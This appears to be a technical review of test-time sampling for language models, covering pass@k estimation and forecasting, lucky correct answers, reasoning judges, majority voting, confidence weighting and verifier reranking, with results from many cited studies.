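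Hu and colleagues used repeated sampling to study abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some small models that scored zero on conventional tests succeeded roughly once in 100,000 attempts, and success rates rose steadily with model size. Using results from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would have a success rate of 5.987% on HumanEval. The actual rate was 5.990%. Other predictions were less accurate. For a task of guessing films from emoji, they used the same method to predict a rate of 0.311%, but the actual rate was 0.261%.

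The estimate *r*/*K* is also biased upwards when *r* is small. If the true rate is 0.1% and sampling stops at the first success, the estimate averages about 0.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. With *r* = 2, the average is about 0.2%. For *r* of at least 2, the formula (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes this bias. The factor by which *r*/*K* overestimates the success rate changes slowly with that rate, so the bias distorts comparisons between weak models less than it distorts their estimated rates.

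PassUntil needs tasks that random guessing cannot pass, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*. The method also cannot distinguish every tiny success rate from zero. On three of eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples.

### Forecasting large *k* from few samples

A company whose model answers millions of requests a day may need to know pass@k for a *k* far larger than it can test. The common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k* and extend it to larger *k*. If pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 30%, the line gives 90% at *k* = 100 and an impossible 270% at *k* = 1,000.

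*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent, but they all come from the same samples. Some points are also noisier than others, and the trend at small *k* may not continue.

Their alternative estimates how difficulty varies between problems. It assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. The method chooses the values that make the observed counts of successes and failures most probable. The forecast is then

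$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}.$$

For example, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 4.5, average accuracy is 10%, pass@20 is 58% and pass@1,000 is 93%. Both pass@k values lie between those of the two earlier examples with the same average accuracy, one with equally hard tasks and the other with half the tasks unsolvable.

Kazdan and colleagues also spend more of their samples on hard problems. At each step, they sample from the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems need fewer samples because, for large *k*, their pass@k is nearly the same whether their success rate is 25% or 75%.

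They tested the forecasts on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. In the main comparison, the forecasting methods could use only 10,000 attempts in total. The new method came closest to the measured results across models and data sets. Forecasts made by extending a line were often above 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which also fitted a distribution, underestimated the rates at large *k*.

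However, a beta distribution gives no problem a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as *k* grows. For the model that can never solve half of its tasks, actual coverage would stop at 50%. A few dozen failures cannot show whether a problem is unsolvable or just very hard, and the forecast assumes it is just very hard. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check success rates below about one in 10,000. Finally, the method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to systems that learn from earlier failures.

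### How temperature and output limits change the curve

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *Code Llama* (2023) similarly reports that higher temperatures lowered pass@1 and raised pass@10 and pass@100.

The reason lies in the mix of easy and hard tasks. For a single task, the best temperature is the same for every *k*, as the blog post *pass at k scaling* (2025) points out, because whatever raises the chance of success per sample raises pass@k too. But suppose a benchmark has one easy task and one hard task:

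| Temperature | Easy task, per sample | Hard task, per sample | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |
| High | 60% | 3% | 32% | 98% |

Which temperature is better depends on the easy task if the model gets one sample. It depends on the hard task if the model gets 100, because the model then solves the easy task at either temperature. A higher temperature helps on the hard task if the model's most probable answer is wrong, because it moves probability from that answer to others.

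Too much randomness also ruins correct answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), a temperature of 0.8 already lowered pass@100 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that does not have to write from left to right. As the temperature rose, its pass@5 on HumanEval climbed from 45.7% to 59.6% and then dropped to 13.7%, while its pass@1 fell from 45.7% to 4.3%.

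A limit on output length can matter even more. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 problems with thinking mode on. When the limit rose from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Under the lower limit, 84% to 90% of outputs ran out of tokens. Many of the apparent failures were therefore unfinished attempts, and drawing more samples under the same limit would have been a poor way to learn what the models could do.

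### When a correct answer is luck

A model that guesses blindly will eventually be right. If each guess has probability *g* of being correct, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *g*)ᵏ. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess has a 0.1% chance of being correct.

| Answer format | One guess | *k* = 16 | *k* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 64% |
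| Nine-digit whole number | about one in a billion | almost 0% | 0.0001% |

A pass@16 of 99% on four-option questions is therefore no evidence of ability. On AIME, uniform guessing alone could produce a pass@1,024 of 64%. Models can also guess better than this by favouring numbers that look plausible for the question.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues looked for lucky guesses among outputs with correct answers. They cut the written reasoning off at different points, had the model continue from each point 128 times, and measured the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. This share should rise along the way if useful reasoning leads to the answer, but in some outputs it stayed near zero until a sudden jump at the end. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B produced a long stretch of reasoning that made no progress, then gave the correct answer,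 80, along with a statement that its reasoning did not support it.

On AIME 2024 problems that the models did not always solve, 20% of correct outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B had such a late jump, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10% for Qwen3-0.6B, 5% to 6% for two Llama 3.1 models and zero for Qwen3-32B. Discounting these outputs substantially lowered pass@k for the two Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025.

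A late jump in success rate does not always indicate a guess, though. Bachmann and colleagues also show a sound solution whose success rate jumped at a final arithmetic step that the model usually got wrong, so their method may discount some real solutions.

Rare correct answers can also come from good reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions were sound and one was flawed.

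The other three came from a problem whose answer key was wrong, so the model scored only when its mistake matched the key. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts. With large samples, the weaker model therefore got credit for an error that the stronger one did not make.

### Requiring sound reasoning as well

CoT-Pass@k is an attempt to exclude lucky answers automatically ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out). Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed it for comparing base models with RL-trained ones. An output counts only if its final answer is correct and its reasoning is too. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that the number *d* of outputs meeting both conditions replaces *c*:

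$$\widehat{\text{CoT-Pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

In the earlier example with 20 samples and three correct answers, suppose only one of the three has sound reasoning. The estimated pass@5 is 60%, but CoT-Pass@5 is 25%.

People can't check the reasoning in many thousands of outputs, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which counted the reasoning as sound if the model approved it at least once, in a majority of its verdicts or every time. They also checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. But repeated verdicts help only if the model's errors vary. If it overlooks the same kind of flaw every time, all three rules will count the reasoning as sound.

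In September 2026, Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether such judges notice bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and edited each one in four ways. Three judges then evaluated the originals and the edited versions, each by a majority of three verdicts. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used, and the other two are larger. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning:

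| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer made wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning and putting the correct answer back at the end lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The two larger judges accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but accepted more again when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. Their verdicts therefore depended mainly on the final answer and on whether the reasoning agreed with it. R1-distill accepted most solutions even when the final answer was wrong.

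Altering one number is a mild test, because the rest of the solution may still be sound and a judge could reasonably treat the change as a slip. Deleting a quarter of the solution makes it more like a lucky guess, although a long solution may reach its answer before the deleted part. The wrong answers are stronger evidence, because both larger judges accepted a solution more often when the wrong number was inserted throughout than when only the last line was changed, even though the first edit damages more of the reasoning.

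The judge Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 percentage points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The difference may be smaller for the newer models because they guess less, or because they write flawed reasoning in a form the judge accepts. CoT-Pass@k cannot tell these explanations apart if the judge misses such errors. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how it responds to damaged reasoning with a correct final answer. They also recommend reporting CoT-Pass@k next to ordinary pass@k, under more than one token limit.

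### Tasks on which large-*k* results can be trusted

A high pass@k at large *k* is convincing when guessing cannot explain it and the evaluator almost never accepts a wrong output. Long exact answers meet the first condition. The answer to Naskręcki's problem, for example, is one large integer that a blind guess would almost never match. Short integer answers are suitable only when *k* is small compared with the number of plausible answers, and multiple-choice questions are suitable only when *k* is no more than a few samples.

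A correct program is hard to guess, but weak tests may accept a faulty one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) re-evaluated models on HumanEval with stricter tests. Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%, pass@10 by up to 24.9% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. The largest reduction grows with k, as expected if each additional sample is another chance for a faulty program to pass.

Tests can also be inconsistent or reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests whose results could change when they ran the same solution again. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, so a correct program passed only if it happened to produce that output.

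Counting rare successes is safest for formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so even one success in 10,000 attempts is a real proof of the formal statement, and a model can hardly guess a long proof. People still have to confirm that the statement means what its author intended, but only once per problem.

Where no such checker exists, people can read the successful outputs themselves. If a model passes a problem in 0.1% of 10,000 samples, they have only ten outputs to read. One sound solution among them shows that the model can produce one.

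## Choosing the most common answer

A person who asks a model a question usually wants one answer and has no answer key. A correct output among 100 samples is then of little use unless there is a way to pick it out. Self-consistency does this by counting. The system samples several outputs in which the model reasons before it answers, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. This takes no further training and no separate evaluator, but software must be able to tell when two answers are the same. (Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends the idea to free text by measuring how similar the samples are.)

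### Adding up the routes to an answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. One of their examples is a question about a 60-mile bike trip. The cyclist stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. With invented probabilities, the model's options might look like this:

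| Reasoning | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract only the first 20 miles | 40 | 30% |
| Subtract both 20 and 15 from 60 | 25 | 25% |
| Place the second stop at mile 45, then subtract 20 | 25 | 20% |
| Other mistakes | Various | 25% |

The most probable route leads to 40, but the two correct routes together have a probability of 45%. In general, the probability of an answer *a* is a sum over all the reasoning paths *r* that end in it:

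$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r, a \mid x).$$

Nobody can list all the paths, but the share of samples that end in *a* is an estimate of this sum.

Voting works well if correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and their results supported it. Replacing greedy decoding with a vote over 40 samples per question raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3. The weakest model they tested, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples were usually enough to get most of the gain. In a test with another version of GPT-3, returning the most probable sample helped much less than choosing the most common answer.

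### Why the vote converges to the modal answer

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's modal answer, the final answer with the largest total probability. Suppose the modal answer A has probability *p*ₐ and a rival B has a lower probability *p*ᵦ. Each sample adds one to A's lead over B with probability *p*ₐ, subtracts one with probability *p*ᵦ, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. After *n* samples the expected lead is *n*(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ), while the typical random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*, so A is almost certain to be ahead of B once *n* is large enough. The same argument applies to every other rival, and there are finitely many because outputs have a maximum length.

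*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives an explicit bound. If there are *m* possible answers and the modal answer leads its closest rival by a margin γ, then

$$P(\text{the vote misses the modal answer}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ is the most probable answer's lead over the second. A lead of 2 percentage points therefore takes about 100 times as many samples to detect as a lead of 20. If two answers are tied as the most probable, taking more samples never produces a stable winner.

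The proof holds whether or not A is correct. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a question tends to 1 if the modal answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore calls voting a "mode amplifier".

The invented question from earlier is an example of the second case. The correct answer has a probability of 15%, one wrong answer has 40%, and every other answer has less than 1%.

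| Samples | At least one is correct | Vote returns the correct answer | Vote returns the 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | about 13% | about 85% |
| 30 | 99% | about 3% | about 97% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 0.02% | almost 100% |

At 30 samples, the correct answer is almost certainly somewhere in the set, and the vote almost certainly returns the wrong one.

Voting can still find the correct answer when only 15% of samples are correct. If the other 85% were scattered over answers with less than 1% each, the correct answer would be the most common and the vote would converge to it. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that a record of which samples were correct is therefore generally not enough to work out how accurate voting would have been. Testers also need to record which wrong answers matched each other.

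The level of agreement does not show which case applies either. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that the winning answer's share of the votes converges to the modal answer's probability, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### The ceiling on a whole benchmark

As the number of samples grows, the average accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose most probable (modal) answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this limit the "modal ceiling". Coverage does not have this limit and keeps rising as long as the model has some chance of solving a problem it has not yet solved.

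They measured the selection gap, which is coverage minus the accuracy of the chosen answers, on published sets of samples. The GSM8K samples come from Brown and colleagues.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | One sample | Vote | Coverage | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 13 points |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 3 points |
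| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 43 points |

On MATH500, the vote's accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its samples. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its mistakes were scattered enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

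Coverage also counts lucky guesses, so the gap reflects these as well as solutions lost in selection. This matters most for the 1-billion-parameter model on MATH500, where nobody checked the reasoning behind the rare correct answers. The GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues read were mostly sound.

Bay and Yearick also show that repeated attempts at one problem add little information about a model's average accuracy, because they all share that problem's difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, *n* attempts carry as much information about average accuracy as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two attempts at different problems. Testers who want a precise average should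 therefore add problems. This limit is unrelated to the modal ceiling. After accounting for shared difficulty, Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between attempts at the same problem, which is consistent with the independence that the convergence proof assumes.

### Better on average but worse on most questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared voting with single samples on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science benchmark. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times.

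| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 | Questions where voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains are larger than the losses. When the most common answer is wrong, the model's accuracy is usually already low, so voting can't lower it much. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six, the model is right 20% of the time and one wrong answer is more common than the right one. On the other four, it is right 55% of the time. A single sample scores 34% on average. With enough votes, accuracy falls to 0% on the six questions and rises to 100% on the four, so the average rises to 40% even though most questions got worse. In Bahuguna's data, the largest gain on a question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses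 were 47 and 46.

The Llama result is weaker evidence than the Qwen result, because Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen's was clearly above it. If a model's answer probabilities were unrelated to which answer was correct, its most common answer would be wrong on about three quarters of four-option questions, so voting would lower accuracy on most of those questions.

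Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the number of votes with the highest measured accuracy for each question, and Qwen scored 48.6%. That figure is somewhat too high because Bahuguna chose and tested the number of votes on the same samples. A practical rule that used only agreement among samples gained nothing over ordinary voting. It drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. With this rule, Qwen scored 36.8%, almost exactly the same as with 64 votes on every question, while using about 37% fewer samples. Even on questions where at least three quarters of all its samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

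Both of these models answer without extended reasoning. To test its effect, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Wrong answers can outvote a correct one only when they match. This probability was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. On MATH500, for example, it rose from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B.

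Reasoning also made mistakes less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. These two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, both for a group of reasoning models and for a group without reasoning.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Instead of counting every sample equally, a system can give each one a weight *w*ᵢ and return the answer with the largest total:

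$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} w_i.$$

A weighted vote gives each output a weight, usually some measure of the model's confidence in it. As the number of samples grows, the result also converges, but to the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. In the example where the correct answer has a probability of 15% and a wrong one has 40%, the correct answer wins only if its samples have, on average, more than about 2.7 (40/15) times the weight of the wrong answer's samples. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) works out the case of two possible answers. If correct samples have twice the average weight of incorrect ones, the correct answer needs a probability above one third to win, rather than the one half a plain vote requires.

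Sequence probability is a poor weight for votes among sampled answers. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM-540B scored 59.9% on GSM8K when each sample's vote was weighted by its full probability, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Adjusting the probabilities for length gave 74.1%, because the adjusted values were so similar that the weights hardly mattered.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had better results by asking the model to judge each of its solutions and weighting each vote by the probability it gave to "correct". Across nine models and four benchmarks, ten weighted votes were on average as accurate as 18.6 plain ones. With the same number of samples, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. By ten samples, plain voting improves so slowly that it needs many more samples to match even a small gain.

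Taubenfeld and colleagues explain why even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can be useless as weights. Like sequence probability, the scores may mostly reflect how hard each question is. If they reflect nothing else, all answers to the same question get the same weight, and weighting doesn't change the vote. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, their best score was higher for the correct answer in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

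Bahuguna found the same contrast with another signal, the odds the model gave its chosen option over the next best one when it wrote the answer. These odds exceeded about 22,000 to one for 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. But among answers to the same question, the odds did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect samples. They were typically just as high for samples that disagreed with the most common answer, with a median of at least 780 million to one. This is probably because the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes it down.

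Discarding the less confident samples affects accuracy more than weighting votes by confidence, but it can lower accuracy as well as raise it. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were along each output. With 512 samples, weighting each vote by the output's average confidence gave almost the same results as a plain vote. They then kept only the 10% of samples with the highest confidence near the end of the output. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, this raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 83.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on so few samples can go wrong if the model is confidently biased towards a mistake.

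Althoubi's test of weighting is the broadest. He tried 280 combinations of seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks, using eight samples per problem. No combination was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, five appeared significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. He did not test discarding samples, and with only eight samples, weights have little opportunity to change the outcome.

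Other recent results also show small gains. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a plain vote over 16 samples scored 78.59% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a weighted vote scored 79.05%, and a perfect choice among the samples would have scored 87.19%. Weighting closed about a twentieth of the selection gap. For agents that carry out tasks on websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.2% with a plain vote and 43.8% with confidence-based filtering and weighting.

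Combining several signals may work better than counting votes alone. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program to rank the different answers by features such as how common each was, how close in meaning it was to the others and how coherent its reasoning was. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, this method did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. Unlike plain voting, it needs training questions with known answers.

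### When to overrule the vote

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured what happens when new evidence can replace the winning answer. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect choice among them would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

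To find answers that the samples had missed, Ma and Zhang collected eight more answers from one of three sources: the same model reasoning again, the same model writing programs to compute the answer, or a different model acting as a helper. If enough of the eight agreed on a different answer, it replaced the one chosen by vote. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each level of agreement. The rows for helper models are averages over three pairs of models.

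| Source of the new answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model reasons again | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs written by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely overturned the vote, as expected, because the new answers come from the same distribution. When the vote was wrong, the eight new answers usually did not agree with each other, and in 31% of these cases at least five of them repeated the wrong answer.

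Programs did better. When five had to agree, they corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and replaced 0.7 correct ones with wrong answers. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 and replaced no correct ones. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared running the programs with asking the model to predict their outputs. The actual outputs overruled 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predicted outputs overruled none. This suggests that running the programs supplied information the model's reasoning lacked, but the 15 votes came from only five questions.

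Requiring more agreement before overruling an answer did not always make the change more reliable. When seven of a more accurate helper's eight answers had to agree, 84% of the changes corrected an error, compared with 54% when all eight had to agree. The unanimous cases came from only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% with its own votes and 83.6% when five matching answers out of eight from Qwen3-30B could overrule it. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers, without the smaller model's 16 samples, scored 84.0%, so the large gains from a more accurate helper do not show that combining models is worthwhile.

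## Choosing with a verifier

With 100 samples, a vote almost never returns the correct answer to the invented question, because one wrong answer is more common (40% of samples against 15%). A verifier judges each candidate separately, so it can select a correct output even if no other sample gives the same answer. How often it does so depends on its error rates and on how rare correct outputs are.

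### Reranking finished outputs and guiding unfinished ones

In best-of-*N* with a verifier, the model writes *N* complete outputs, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the verifier only accepts or rejects outputs, the system returns an accepted output. This method, called reranking, can only choose among outputs the model has already produced.

There are two main kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution and usually learns from solutions whose answers are known to be right or wrong. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) cites papers from 2021 and 2023 for the two designs. The models in those papers are outdated, but the distinction is still useful.

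A process reward model can rerank finished outputs, for example by the score of their weakest step. It can also guide the generation itself:

1. The model proposes several possible next steps.
2. The verifier scores the solution so far with each of these steps added.
3. The system keeps the best one or few and drops the rest.
4. It repeats this until a solution is complete.

Beam search can rank partial solutions by a verifier's score instead of their probability. This changes which outputs appear, which matters most for rare ones. Suppose a solution needs four correct steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. On average, one complete sample in 10,000 would be correct. With a perfect verifier for single steps, the system would need about ten proposals per step, or 40 in all.

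Guidance can go wrong because an unfinished solution has no final answer to check and can be harder to judge than a finished one. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good first step, the system loses every solution that starts with it.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the simplest kind of reranking, in which the verifier accepts or rejects each output and the system returns a random accepted one. If the verifier accepts nothing, the system gives no answer, which counts as a failure. For one question, let *p* be the probability that a sample is correct, τ the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Each sample is then both correct and acceptable to the verifier with probability *a*, and acceptable at all with probability *s*:

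$$a = \tau p, \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

If the samples are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. An accepted output is correct with probability *a*/*s*, however many others the verifier accepts. Multiplying the two gives the chance of returning a correct answer:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

As *N* grows, the bracket approaches one and success approaches *a*/*s*, the verifier's precision on that question. More samples can't raise success above that limit. The table uses a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones.

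| Chance that one sample is correct | *S* with 1 sample | *S* with 10 | *S* with 100 | Ceiling | Coverage with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.5% | 56% | 61% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but its precision falls because correct outputs become rarer relative to wrong ones. For the ceiling to exceed 50%, the false acceptance rate *f* must be below τ*p*/(1 − *p*), which is 16% in the first row, 0.9% in the second and 0.009% in the third. A verifier that works well on questions a model often solves can therefore be useless for recovering its rarest successes.

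This is another reason to use guidance. In the four-step example, at most 0.09% of the complete outputs this verifier accepted would be correct. If it judged single steps with the same error rates, half of the steps it accepted would be correct, and all four would be correct about 6% of the time.

With one sample, the chance of success is τ*p*, which is never higher than *p*. Iyengar found this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes faults in real software. When the agent had one attempt and a language model had to approve each fix, the share of resolved faults fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good fixes.

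With few samples and a very accurate verifier, false acceptances have little effect. Iyengar proves that they lower the chance of success by at most the number of samples, *N*, times the false-acceptance rate, *f*. For ten samples and a rate of 0.1%, that is at most one percentage point.

The same formula applies if a system draws samples one at a time and returns the first the verifier accepts. Stopping there saves work without lowering accuracy. In Iyengar's simulations of programming problems, it saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

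The false-acceptance rate can depend heavily on which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose that, on the invented question, the verifier always accepts the wrong answer that the model gives 40% of the time, perhaps because the verifier makes the same mistake, and rejects every other wrong answer. The ceiling is then 25% instead of 61%.

### Adding errors to a perfect verifier

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) measured the effect of verifier errors by adding them deliberately. A 1-billion-parameter base model answered each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times. Hou selected one answer per question using the true grader, then repeated the selection after reversing a random share of the grader's verdicts. Another verifier checked only whether the answer was in the required format.

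| Way of choosing among 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 20.9% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| True grader (equal to coverage) | 77.2% |
| True grader, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| True grader, 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| True grader, 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Format check only | 21.3% |

Reversing one in ten of the verifier's verdicts removed 43% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. When three in ten were reversed, the verifier did much worse than a simple vote.

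If the model had been right 20.9% of the time on every question, the formula would give a ceiling of 70% for the verifier with a 10% error rate. The actual result was much lower, probably because success rates varied between questions. On questions the model rarely solved, most of the answers that passed the verifier were wrong.

The same errors did much less damage when Hou used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from accurate rewards. Training averages over many verdicts, while selection depends on the few that decide which answer is chosen. The format check was also a poor reward, achieving only 16% to 30% of the improvement. Its errors are systematic, so they do not average out.

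### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Test suites are among the best verifiers in common use, but faulty programs sometimes pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the consequences on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much stricter tests to check which were correct.

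The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits how far a weak model can catch up by sampling more programs, because its accuracy approaches the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program, so no amount of sampling against those tests would have let them match it.

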